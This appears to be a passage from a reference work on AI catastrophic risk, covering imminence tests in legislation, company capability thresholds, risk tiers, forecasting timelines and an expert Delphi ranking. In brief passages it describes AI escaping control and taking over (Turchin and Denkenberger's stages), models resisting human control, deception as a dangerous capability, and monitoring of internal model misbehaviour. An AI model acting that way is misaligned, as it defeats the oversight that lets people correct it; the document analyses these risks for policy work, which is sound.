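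The last test, imminence, matters most when a government wants to act before any harm has happened. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

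There is a case for requiring that a harm be imminent. Blocking a product is a drastic power, and an official who can use it because of a remote possibility can use it against almost any model. But the last chance to prevent a harm can come long before the harm. If a model would probably let a small group cause a disaster within three years of its release, the risk is severe and likely, yet a judge might well find that it isn't imminent. If the developer then publishes the weights, no later order can recall them. How much the test would restrict the government depends on whether courts require the disaster itself to be imminent or only the decision that makes it unavoidable.

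In California and New York, imminence only shortens the deadline for reporting an incident. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A developer who fails to recognize that the risk is imminent must still report the incident by the normal deadline.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. It differs from other catastrophic risks because humanity could not recover, and the death toll is only a rough guide to whether recovery is possible. An event that killed 800 million people would be worse than either world war, but it would leave more than 7 billion alive, with most of the world's knowledge and much of its industry. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth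 century, and the population recovered in about two centuries.

Conversely, a worldwide regime that nobody could ever remove might come to power with few deaths and still be an existential catastrophe, because it would permanently prevent most of what people could otherwise have done. The top level of the Delphi rubric covers both recoverable and unrecoverable disasters, so the panel's probabilities of catastrophe are not probabilities of extinction.

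Some definitions are narrower. The US Act of 2022 counts only human extinction as existential, so it would leave out both the permanent regime and a collapse from which a few million survivors never rebuilt. The forecasting tournament had a separate question on extinction, which it defined as a world population below 5,000.

How much this line matters depends on how a person values future generations. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because the survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. Someone who counts only people alive today would disagree, since the smaller war already kills 99% of them. These two people could agree on every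 probability and still rank a very deadly epidemic and a small risk of extinction in opposite orders.

Recoverability is hard to use as a criterion because it is a prediction. Researchers can count the dead within months or years of a disaster, but it may take generations to learn whether a society will recover. Recovery depends on what remains and on whether anything is still working against it. An epidemic eventually ends, but a regime or an AI system that holds on to power could prevent recovery for as long as it lasts. Some AI risks might therefore be existential at death tolls from which a society would recover after a natural disaster.

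### How companies turn harms into capabilities

A harm threshold is of limited use to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because the developer can count deaths only after they happen. Companies therefore use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which they require stronger safeguards. SB 53 defines how large the harm must be, and builds on this practice by requiring each large developer to describe how it sets and tests thresholds for abilities that could lead to such harm.

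OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas. A model reaches High if it significantly increases a danger that already exists, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent:

- **Biology and chemistry.** High means meaningful help for people with basic training in making known threats. Critical means enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or carrying out the whole process without a person.
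- **Cybersecurity.** At High, the model removes the bottlenecks that keep attacks small, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. At Critical, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems on its own, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal.
- **AI self-improvement.** High is roughly equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of Critical is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months.

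For biology and cybersecurity, a High rating requires safeguards against misuse before the model is released outside the company. In all three areas, it requires tighter security. Large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, the framework requires it to "halt further development".

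The first case arose in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. It had rated its earlier models High. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what followed. The company had already been tightening security after a separate incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It also required stricter isolation from the internet and monitored all use of Astra that involved tools. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

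OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the model's Critical rating, the company's first. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that OpenAI had released the model by 4 September, about a month after the pause.

Whether this was the halt that the framework requires is debatable. Some of Astra's training and testing continued because it met the new security requirements, while a significant number of other workloads stayed paused. A reader of the 2025 text might have expected a more complete halt, but the text requires one only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and it lets OpenAI decide what those are. The threshold changed the company's behaviour at considerable cost, but it didn't keep the model off the market for long. OpenAI has since announced that it will revise the framework.

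Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons of this kind. The higher one concerns models helping expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to the model's September 2026 system card. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one.

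At the lower threshold, Anthropic uses filters that block dangerous requests and protects the model more strongly against theft. It first introduced both safeguards in May 2025. The consequences of the higher threshold are less definite. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to holding back a model until the matching safeguards were ready. In February 2026, version 3 replaced much of that commitment with published plans, regular risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry.

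Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. It takes a more exploratory approach to models that resist human control. If a model reaches a threshold, the company plans tighter security and writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model. For automated AI research, the company extends these steps to large-scale internal use, where a model could do harm without being released.

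The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) leaves even more to the developer. Companies that sign it define their own tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what models can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't yet reached. A company may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model. The code doesn't tie these tiers or decisions to a number of deaths, so two companies that sign it can set quite different thresholds.

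OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out its tiers for the Code. Tiers 2 and 3 for cyberattacks and biology repeat the descriptions of High and Critical almost word for word. OpenAI thus uses the same capability thresholds for two harm thresholds, one at 50 deaths and the other in the thousands. A model that could contribute to a disaster with 60 deaths might be far less capable than one that could contribute to thousands of deaths, so the same capability thresholds seem unlikely to be right for both.

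### A capability is not yet a harm

The mismatch arises because capability tests in general measure what a model can do, while the harm also depends on who uses it, what they intend, what safeguards they meet and how well their targets can defend themselves. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose that developers estimate that harm directly. Their proposal came out of a meeting the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. It would sort AI systems into common tiers by expected harm, stated where possible as an X% chance of Y deaths or Y dollars in damage.

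Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to use a model in an attack that would kill 10,000 people if it succeeded. With good safeguards, each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, so the expected toll is 10 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 100 deaths a year. If someone steals the model and removes the safeguards, the chance rises to 1 in 50 and the expected toll rises to 2,000 deaths a year. The model would get the same score on a capability test in both cases.

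A risk tier would need to account for unlikely disasters as well as average outcomes. Caputo and colleagues illustrate this with a matrix in which an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, but raising those chances to 95% and 5% might make both unacceptable. They want developers to classify a system before training, during training and after release. A released model can move up a tier without changing, for example because a skilled new criminal group appears or someone finds a way around its safeguards.

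Common tiers would also make companies easier to compare. Each company now assesses its own models, but the public bears the combined risk from all of them. Caputo and colleagues argue that the public and governments should decide how much of that risk is acceptable, because a company under competitive pressure has reasons to set a limit that its next model can meet.

An obvious objection is that nobody knows the numbers. In the example above, the number of groups and their chance of success are both guesses, and if each were off by a factor of ten, the answer could be off by a factor of a hundred. Caputo and colleagues accept much of this. They think cyberattacks are a good place to start, because organisations already report many attacks and minor ones will probably come before major ones. Where estimates are too uncertain, they would use detailed scenarios instead, and where scenarios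 don't work either, they would rely on capabilities alone. Loss of control is one of the hard cases because its possible outcomes vary so widely.

Raman and colleagues are more cautious about numbers. They also call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but say that capability thresholds avoid the compounding uncertainty of estimating likelihood. For rare disasters, the range of a risk estimate may be too broad to provide a clear threshold. They recommend using several criteria together and settling for thresholds that are "good, not perfect". This seems right for the decision to release a model, which can't wait for an agreed estimate of how many terrorists there are. The Oxford approach is more useful for deciding how strong the safeguards should be, because it requires a company to write down how much each one is supposed to reduce the harm.

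Their most practical advice is to leave margins of safety. For models whose weights a company plans to publish, they suggest setting the threshold well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway there, since others can improve the model after release. Some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because people have often found ways round them. They also recommend looking at the whole plausible range of a test result, not only the average. Suppose the limit is a 10-point rise in users' success at a dangerous task, and a study finds a rise of 8 points with a plausible range from 2 to 14. Because the top of the range is over the limit, they would want a larger study before anyone treated the model as safe.

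A cautious threshold will sometimes delay a model that was never dangerous. OpenAI accepted that risk with Astra. It imposed extra monitoring on 7 August, when it knew only that the model might have Critical abilities, and concluded on 1 September that it did. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, it would have trained and tested the model with weaker protection for more than three weeks.

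## Judging when a risk will arrive

Whether AI-enabled cyberattacks had arrived by September 2026 depends on which event counts as arrival. Criminals had been using AI in attacks for years, and OpenAI confirmed that month that its Astra model had Critical cyber abilities. But no cyberattack had come close to killing a million people, the Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe.

### Four meanings of "when"

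A date for an AI risk can refer to any of these events:

- The *first harm*: AI hurts someone or costs them money, however little.
- The *first capable model*: a developer trains a model that could make a catastrophe possible.
- The *first plausible catastrophe*: the other conditions are in place too. Someone who would misuse the model has access to it, or a system that could fail disastrously depends on it, and the defences are too weak.
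- The *last chance to prevent it*: after this date, nobody can get protection ready in time.

In December 2023 the Singapore delegates listed AI-assisted cybercrime as already happening, and the first harm had occurred by then. The first capable model came nearly three years later, if OpenAI's Critical rating is the test. To close hospitals in several countries for weeks, attackers would also have to get such a model without its safeguards before the hospitals fixed their weak points. That could still be years away.

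The last chance to act is the hardest of the four dates to estimate, because it depends on how long protection takes as well as when the harm would come. In an invented example, hospitals need four years to replace their most vulnerable computers, and the chance of a catastrophic attack is 10% by the end of 2030 and 50% by the end of 2036. If the hospitals start at the end of 2026, they finish at the end of 2030, with a 10% chance of being too late. A health ministry that treats 2036 as the expected date of the attack might wait until the end of 2032 to start, which would raise that chance to 50%. To prepare in time, the ministry has to plan for the early part of the range as well as the middle.

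### Calendar horizons

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, asks experts about fixed periods. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), more than 1,300 experts estimated the "likely impact (severity)" of 33 risks over two years and over ten, on a scale from 1 to 7. One of the 33 is "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". Several others overlap with it or with the six risks in this reference:

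| Risk in the 2026 survey | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Cyber insecurity | 6 | 8 |
| State-based armed conflict | 5 | 12 |
| Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment | 13 | 14 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 24 | 3 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28 | 20 |

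AI rises further between the two-year and ten-year rankings than any other risk. The pattern was similar a year earlier, when more than 900 experts ranked it 31st over two years and 6th over ten. *3 surprising findings in this year's Global Risks Report* (Atkinson and Markovitz, 2025) asked whether the low two-year rank meant people were underestimating how fast AI could do harm.

The survey's categories may also explain AI's 30th place. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see AI's harms either as fairly distant or as part of more current risks, such as misinformation and armed conflict. Someone who fears AI-written propaganda can rate misinformation highly, and someone who fears AI-assisted hacking can do the same with cyber insecurity. Both risks rank near the top over two years, so AI's ranking may reflect only the harms that respondents did not count elsewhere.

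The same report ranks AI 8th for 2026 but 30th for the two years to 2028 because the two rankings used different questions. For 2026, each expert picked the one risk most likely to cause a material global crisis that year, and 4% of them, about 50 people, picked AI. A small group of worried experts can lift a risk to 8th place this way even if most respondents give it a low severity score. The three ranks therefore don't show that the danger fades after 2026 and then returns.

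A risk's rank also depends on the scores of the other risks. Geoeconomic confrontation, which covers sanctions, tariffs and similar pressure between states, ranks 1st over the two-year horizon but 19th over the ten-year one, and any risk that overtakes it gains a place even if its own severity score stays the same. AI rises in the ranking partly because its severity score increases, by one of the largest amounts in the survey. But the score measures "likely impact", which combines how bad a harm would be with how probable it is, so it can't show whether the experts expect AI's harms to become worse, more probable, or both.

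Over a longer period, technological risks have moved up the list. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026), the only technological ones among the top risks in 2022 were cyber insecurity, 7th in the two-year ranking, and adverse technological advances, 8th in the ten-year ranking. By 2026, the ten-year top ten included three technological risks.

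### Stages instead of years

Another way to date a risk is to say how advanced AI must be before it can happen. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), did this for disasters that would end civilization or kill everyone. They used three main stages:

- *Narrow AI* is good at particular tasks. The dangers include accidents in critical infrastructure, misuse in biotechnology and swarms of small armed drones.
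- *Young AI* is more capable than most people and has begun to improve itself. It might turn against its makers and escape their control.
- *Mature AI* has taken over the Earth. The dangers now come from its goals, from faults in its design or from conflict with another AI.

Turchin and Denkenberger took approximate dates from a 2017 survey of AI researchers rather than trying to predict dates themselves. The survey gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, and about a tenth of the researchers expected it as early as 2023. The classification doesn't need precise dates. The order of its stages can still be right even if human-level AI comes decades before 2061.

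They argue that because AI's power grows over time, the stage a disaster belongs to gives an estimate of the "time to prepare the defense". This is close to the idea of a last chance, but the stages differ greatly in length. Narrow AI has existed for decades, whereas a self-improving AI might pass through several of the later stages in weeks. Work on any protection that takes years to build would have to start before young AI appears.

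A stage also covers only the AI side of a disaster. In one of their scenarios, a computer virus uses narrow AI to attack robots and other connected machines. The damage it could do grows with the number of such machines, even if the virus's AI stays the same. They therefore expect this threat to be greater if superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives late.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's three tiers of weapons technology combine timing with other considerations. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* singles out biological weapons and cyberattacks as near-term concerns because AI would contribute mainly through software, the potential damage is high and the weapons are becoming easier to spread. The role of software is a good reason to expect these risks early, since no hardware, such as a drone fleet, has to be built first. The potential damage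 makes them more worrying but doesn't affect when they will arrive.

Martin also planned to score each disaster scenario from 1 to 10 for likelihood and for the chance that it would become an existential catastrophe, and says the scores rest on initial intuition. The work drew on thin evidence from a 2019 survey in which researchers estimated the probability of several AI disasters. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 out of 7.

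### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Enough forecasts have now come due to check some of them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions. Todd, who writes about AI and had made some of the forecasts, found that nearly everyone had expected progress to be slower than it was:

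| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
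| AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet, as of October 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public made the least accurate forecasts. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

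Todd gives two reasons for the slow forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread what low test scores mean. On a steady trend of this kind, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. A model that fails almost every question may be only a few doublings from passing most. Test scores may therefore give little warning, because they can stay low until shortly before the ability appears.

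Some forecasts were accurate or too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for a group of tests related to AI research was mostly accurate. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that the measurable parts of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change predicted to take a year takes about 18 months. They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026, and Todd puts the overall pace at 70–90%. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, predicting $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

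The 2022 forecasting tournament gives little reason to think that one kind of forecaster is reliably better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, which covered subjects such as AI tests, bioweapons and renewable energy, had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall. Todd's comparison favours the AI experts, but it covers only AI, in a period of unusually fast progress.

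### Errors about capability and errors about harm

Most of Todd's examples concern what AI can do or how much money it earns, but the last row of the table concerns GDP and employment. Most forecasters expected no large effect on either by now, and Todd says they were right. The same people could expect a model's abilities years later than they arrived and still be correct about its effects on the economy.

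Predictions of harm are harder to check, as a government forecast shows. The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, from 2023, rated it "unlikely", defined as a 25–35% chance, that generative AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025. The forecast seems to have held, since OpenAI's first Critical rating came in September 2026, at least eight months after the forecast period ended. But anyone who took "unlikely by 2025" to mean "a long way off" had little time to prepare.

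The government's forecasts of harm are vaguer. It expected digital risks such as fraud and cyberattacks to be the most likely and to have the highest impact, but gave no figures for the number of attacks or the amount of money involved. It thought it highly likely that criminals' use of AI would make scams and ransomware more frequent and sophisticated, but even a tiny increase would make that forecast correct. It also thought it almost certain that unanticipated threats would emerge, which almost any new threat would confirm. The assessment excluded military uses, so it doesn't help estimate when the risks from autonomous weapons or a nuclear command-and-control failure will arrive.

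One of the government's judgements is more useful because it identifies a bottleneck. It thought the need for physical supplies would almost certainly still impede sophisticated AI-assisted physical attacks. If that is right, a catastrophe might not become plausible until years after the first capable model, depending on how easily people can get materials and equipment.

When AI advances faster than expected, forecasters have to decide how far to move the date of each harm. Suppose a forecaster expected a dangerous ability in 2030 and a catastrophe in 2034, but the ability arrives in 2026. If the forecaster allowed four years for criminals to learn to use the model, the catastrophe might now come in 2030. But if the forecaster chose 2034 because a vulnerable industry would have connected all its machines to the internet by then, the date might hardly change. Readers can't correct a forecast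 that gives only the year of the catastrophe, because they don't know what the delay depended on.

The absence of a disaster is also weak evidence that a warning was wrong. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening within five years, there is a 90% chance that it won't happen in that time. The warning may also have persuaded people to prevent it. Forecasts of AI test scores are easier to learn from because new scores come out often and nobody is trying to stop them from rising.

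### What "near-term" and "long-term" leave out

Many arguments about AI use neither dates nor stages, only the words "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that this pair of words merges at least four distinctions:

- *capabilities*: whether the problem comes from today's AI or from much more advanced systems
- *impacts*: whether the effects on society are immediate or far in the future
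- *certainty*: whether people understand the problem fairly well or have to speculate
- *extremity*: whether the concern is with harm at every scale or mainly with very large harms

Each of these is a matter of degree, and a problem can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. For example, an algorithm already in use could make inequality worse in ways that last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such problems because they fit neither the near-term nor the long-term camp. They have a similar worry about effects five to ten years away.

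Autonomous weapons show how confusing the labels can be. Prunkl and Whittlestone list the ethical problems of these weapons among the issues that people usually call near-term, but Martin puts autonomous drones in the intermediate tier. They could still agree about dates, because an army can face the ethical problems as soon as it considers buying one such weapon, whereas a global catastrophe would probably take many.

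The labels also make it unclear what people are arguing about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned of such a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume superintelligence was imminent. Etzioni was disputing when the first capable model would arrive. Someone who thinks preparation could take decades can accept Etzioni's date and still want to start now.

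The AI researcher Andrew Ng raised a better objection. He compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, arguing that nobody can work productively on a problem that remote. If he is right, work on prevention can start too early as well as too late, and the useful period in between may be short. But the comparison is less apt now that advanced AI is much closer. Most of the researchers surveyed in December 2024 would have considered an AI that could solve a Millennium Prize problem a long-term prospect, and it arrived less than two years later.

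Some disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the dates. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that someone who gives priority to the worst-off may choose to work on AI and social justice regardless of the forecasts. Others believe that people alive now have a stronger claim than future generations. Researchers give their critics a definite position to answer when they state which of these beliefs they hold and which of the four distinctions they mean.

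### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm

The debate over near-term and long-term risks has become heated partly because many critics think that attention to one comes at the expense of the other. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes to dispute it. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the UK's House of Lords thought that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, but also that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. The same article argues that rich countries' focus on existential risk brings more investment into the digital economy at the expense of people in poorer countries whom AI is already harming.

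Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the charge that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

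The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising the average rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points, whereas the critics' argument implied that concern about these harms would fall. Whatever they had read, people in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and gave the two about the same rating for impact.

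One result does fit the critics' prediction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, this result just missed statistical significance (P = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its figures imply a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop of 0.42 looks unlikely, at least among Americans.

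Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the experiments as showing that the distraction claim is false. Participants read a few headlines once and could rate every risk as highly as they liked, whereas critics are often worried about years of news coverage and about officials who have to choose between risks. A regulator that moves investigators from fraud to biological weapons has fewer left for fraud, no matter how worried the public remains about it. Testing for that kind of distraction would require tracking budgets and staff.

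Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They found that people become more concerned when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. If public concern depends this much on how close a harm feels, voters may not demand protection against a catastrophe until it is too late to prepare.

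## Combining severity, likelihood and time into a ranking

Ranking AI risks in a single list requires combining each risk's severity, likelihood and timing. The Delphi study's ranking depends heavily on how the team averaged the experts' answers, and other groups of forecasters have given far lower probabilities of catastrophe than those experts did.

### The design of the Delphi study

The 272 experts came from 37 countries. Of those who gave an employer, about two thirds worked at universities or other research organisations and nine worked at frontier AI companies. To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk.

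The study ran in three rounds. In September 2025, the experts picked the risks they knew about from a list of 24 and, for each one, spread 100 points over the five severity levels. They could revise their answers in October and November after seeing histograms and comments from the previous round, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes the five-year horizon as a compromise between three years, which might have tied the experts too closely to what AI could already do, and ten or fifteen, which would have added a lot of guesswork.

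Each expert answered for two scenarios. In *business as usual*, organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no AI-specific safeguards. In *pragmatic mitigations*, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team deliberately didn't specify these efforts further, and accepts that experts may have imagined different policies.

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

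| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

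"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the AI's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to stay ahead.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Competitive dynamics fell furthest down the list, with its probability dropping from 16.6% to 7%. The experts may think it is easier to slow a race than to restructure an economy. But the team also points out that a risk that starts high has more room to fall, and that it can't separate the two explanations with this study.

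Two features of the design limit how well the ranking applies to the six risks in this reference. First, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and biological weapons all belong to one category, so the panel never ranked them against each other. An AI-assisted biological weapon also fits under dangerous capabilities, so it falls into two of the top three categories. Second, different people rated different risks. Only 34 experts claimed knowledge of environmental harm, against 84 for weapons and cyberattacks, so a comparison between these risks is partly a comparison between two groups of people.

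All the experts were asked to choose up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8% and power centralisation by 23.5%, which roughly matches the severity ranking. Overreliance on AI, however, ranked 8th among the worries but 20th by severity. The team suggests that people find some risks outside their own field especially vivid, or that they care about something the severity scale doesn't measure.

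### What an average of severity levels hides

Mean severity is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability. If p1 is the probability of negligible harm, p2 of minor harm, and so on up to p5 for catastrophe, then:

mean severity = (1 × p1) + (2 × p2) + (3 × p3) + (4 × p4) + (5 × p5)

Very different risks can have the same average. Here are two invented ones:

| | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) | Mean severity |
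|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0% | 10% | 45% | 40% | 5% | 3.40 |
| Risk B | 10% | 15% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 3.40 |

The sum for Risk A is 0 + 0.20 + 1.35 + 1.60 + 0.25 = 3.40, and for Risk B it is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.75 + 1.00 + 1.25 = 3.40. The totals are equal, but Risk B is five times as likely to end in catastrophe and also more likely to cause very little harm.

The averages match because the formula treats every step between levels as the same size, but in money the higher steps can be much larger. Suppose a substantial loss is $10 million, a severe one $1 billion and a catastrophic one $100 billion, all of which fit the Delphi rubric. The expected loss is then about $5.4 billion for Risk A and $25 billion for Risk B, nearly all of it from the top level. ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that the Delphi team cites, advises ranking risks by impact weighted by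 likelihood. Mean severity is similar, but it uses level numbers instead of amounts of harm.

The real results have the same problem. False information scores 3.44 and weapons and cyberattacks 3.49, close to a tie on a five-point scale, yet the panel put their chances of catastrophe at 12.8% and 21.0%. The intervals around those two percentages overlap, so the true gap in the experts' opinions could be smaller. Without the catastrophic level, false information averages 3.21 and weapons and cyberattacks 3.09. The overall scores are close because the panel expected false information to be worse on average if no catastrophe occurs, but thought it less likely to cause one.

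Neither order is wrong. An agency that deals with everyday harm might reasonably put false information first, while one that plans for disasters should look at the chance of catastrophe and mostly ignore mean severity. The study publishes both figures, so the main danger is quoting a rank without saying which figure it is based on. The top five risks differ by at most 0.05 points in mean severity, too little to support any order among them.

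The probabilities of catastrophe are easy to misread too. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* described the top figures as a one-in-five chance of mass harm "that could kill millions". But a loss of $100 billion or a worldwide loss of privacy would also meet the study's threshold, even if nobody died, and the experts didn't say which kind of harm they meant.

The separate probabilities of the 18 risks aren't enough to calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, because that also depends on how the risks are correlated. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If the same events would set off all of them, it could be little higher than the chance of the most likely one, about 21.5%. The team didn't ask for this joint probability and expects the catastrophes to be correlated.

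### Why other forecasts are so much lower

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts from industry, academia and policy, which had 339 members when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described it. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The estimates from the institute's 2022 tournament of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts were no more alarming. The Delphi team puts those for 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%.

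A third set of figures comes from AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026) introduced AIRO, a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models. The median chance was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

The best models now forecast about as accurately as superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. But a benchmark can only score questions with known answers, and nobody will know the answer to the 2050 question for decades. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model also does its own web research. It can therefore find the human forecasts, so its agreement with them isn't independent support.

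One group of experts puts the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5% and another at 0.3%, a roughly 70-fold difference, but much of the gap comes from how each defines a catastrophe. The institute counts only events that kill at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 times the Delphi threshold for deaths, and excludes financial losses and lost freedoms.

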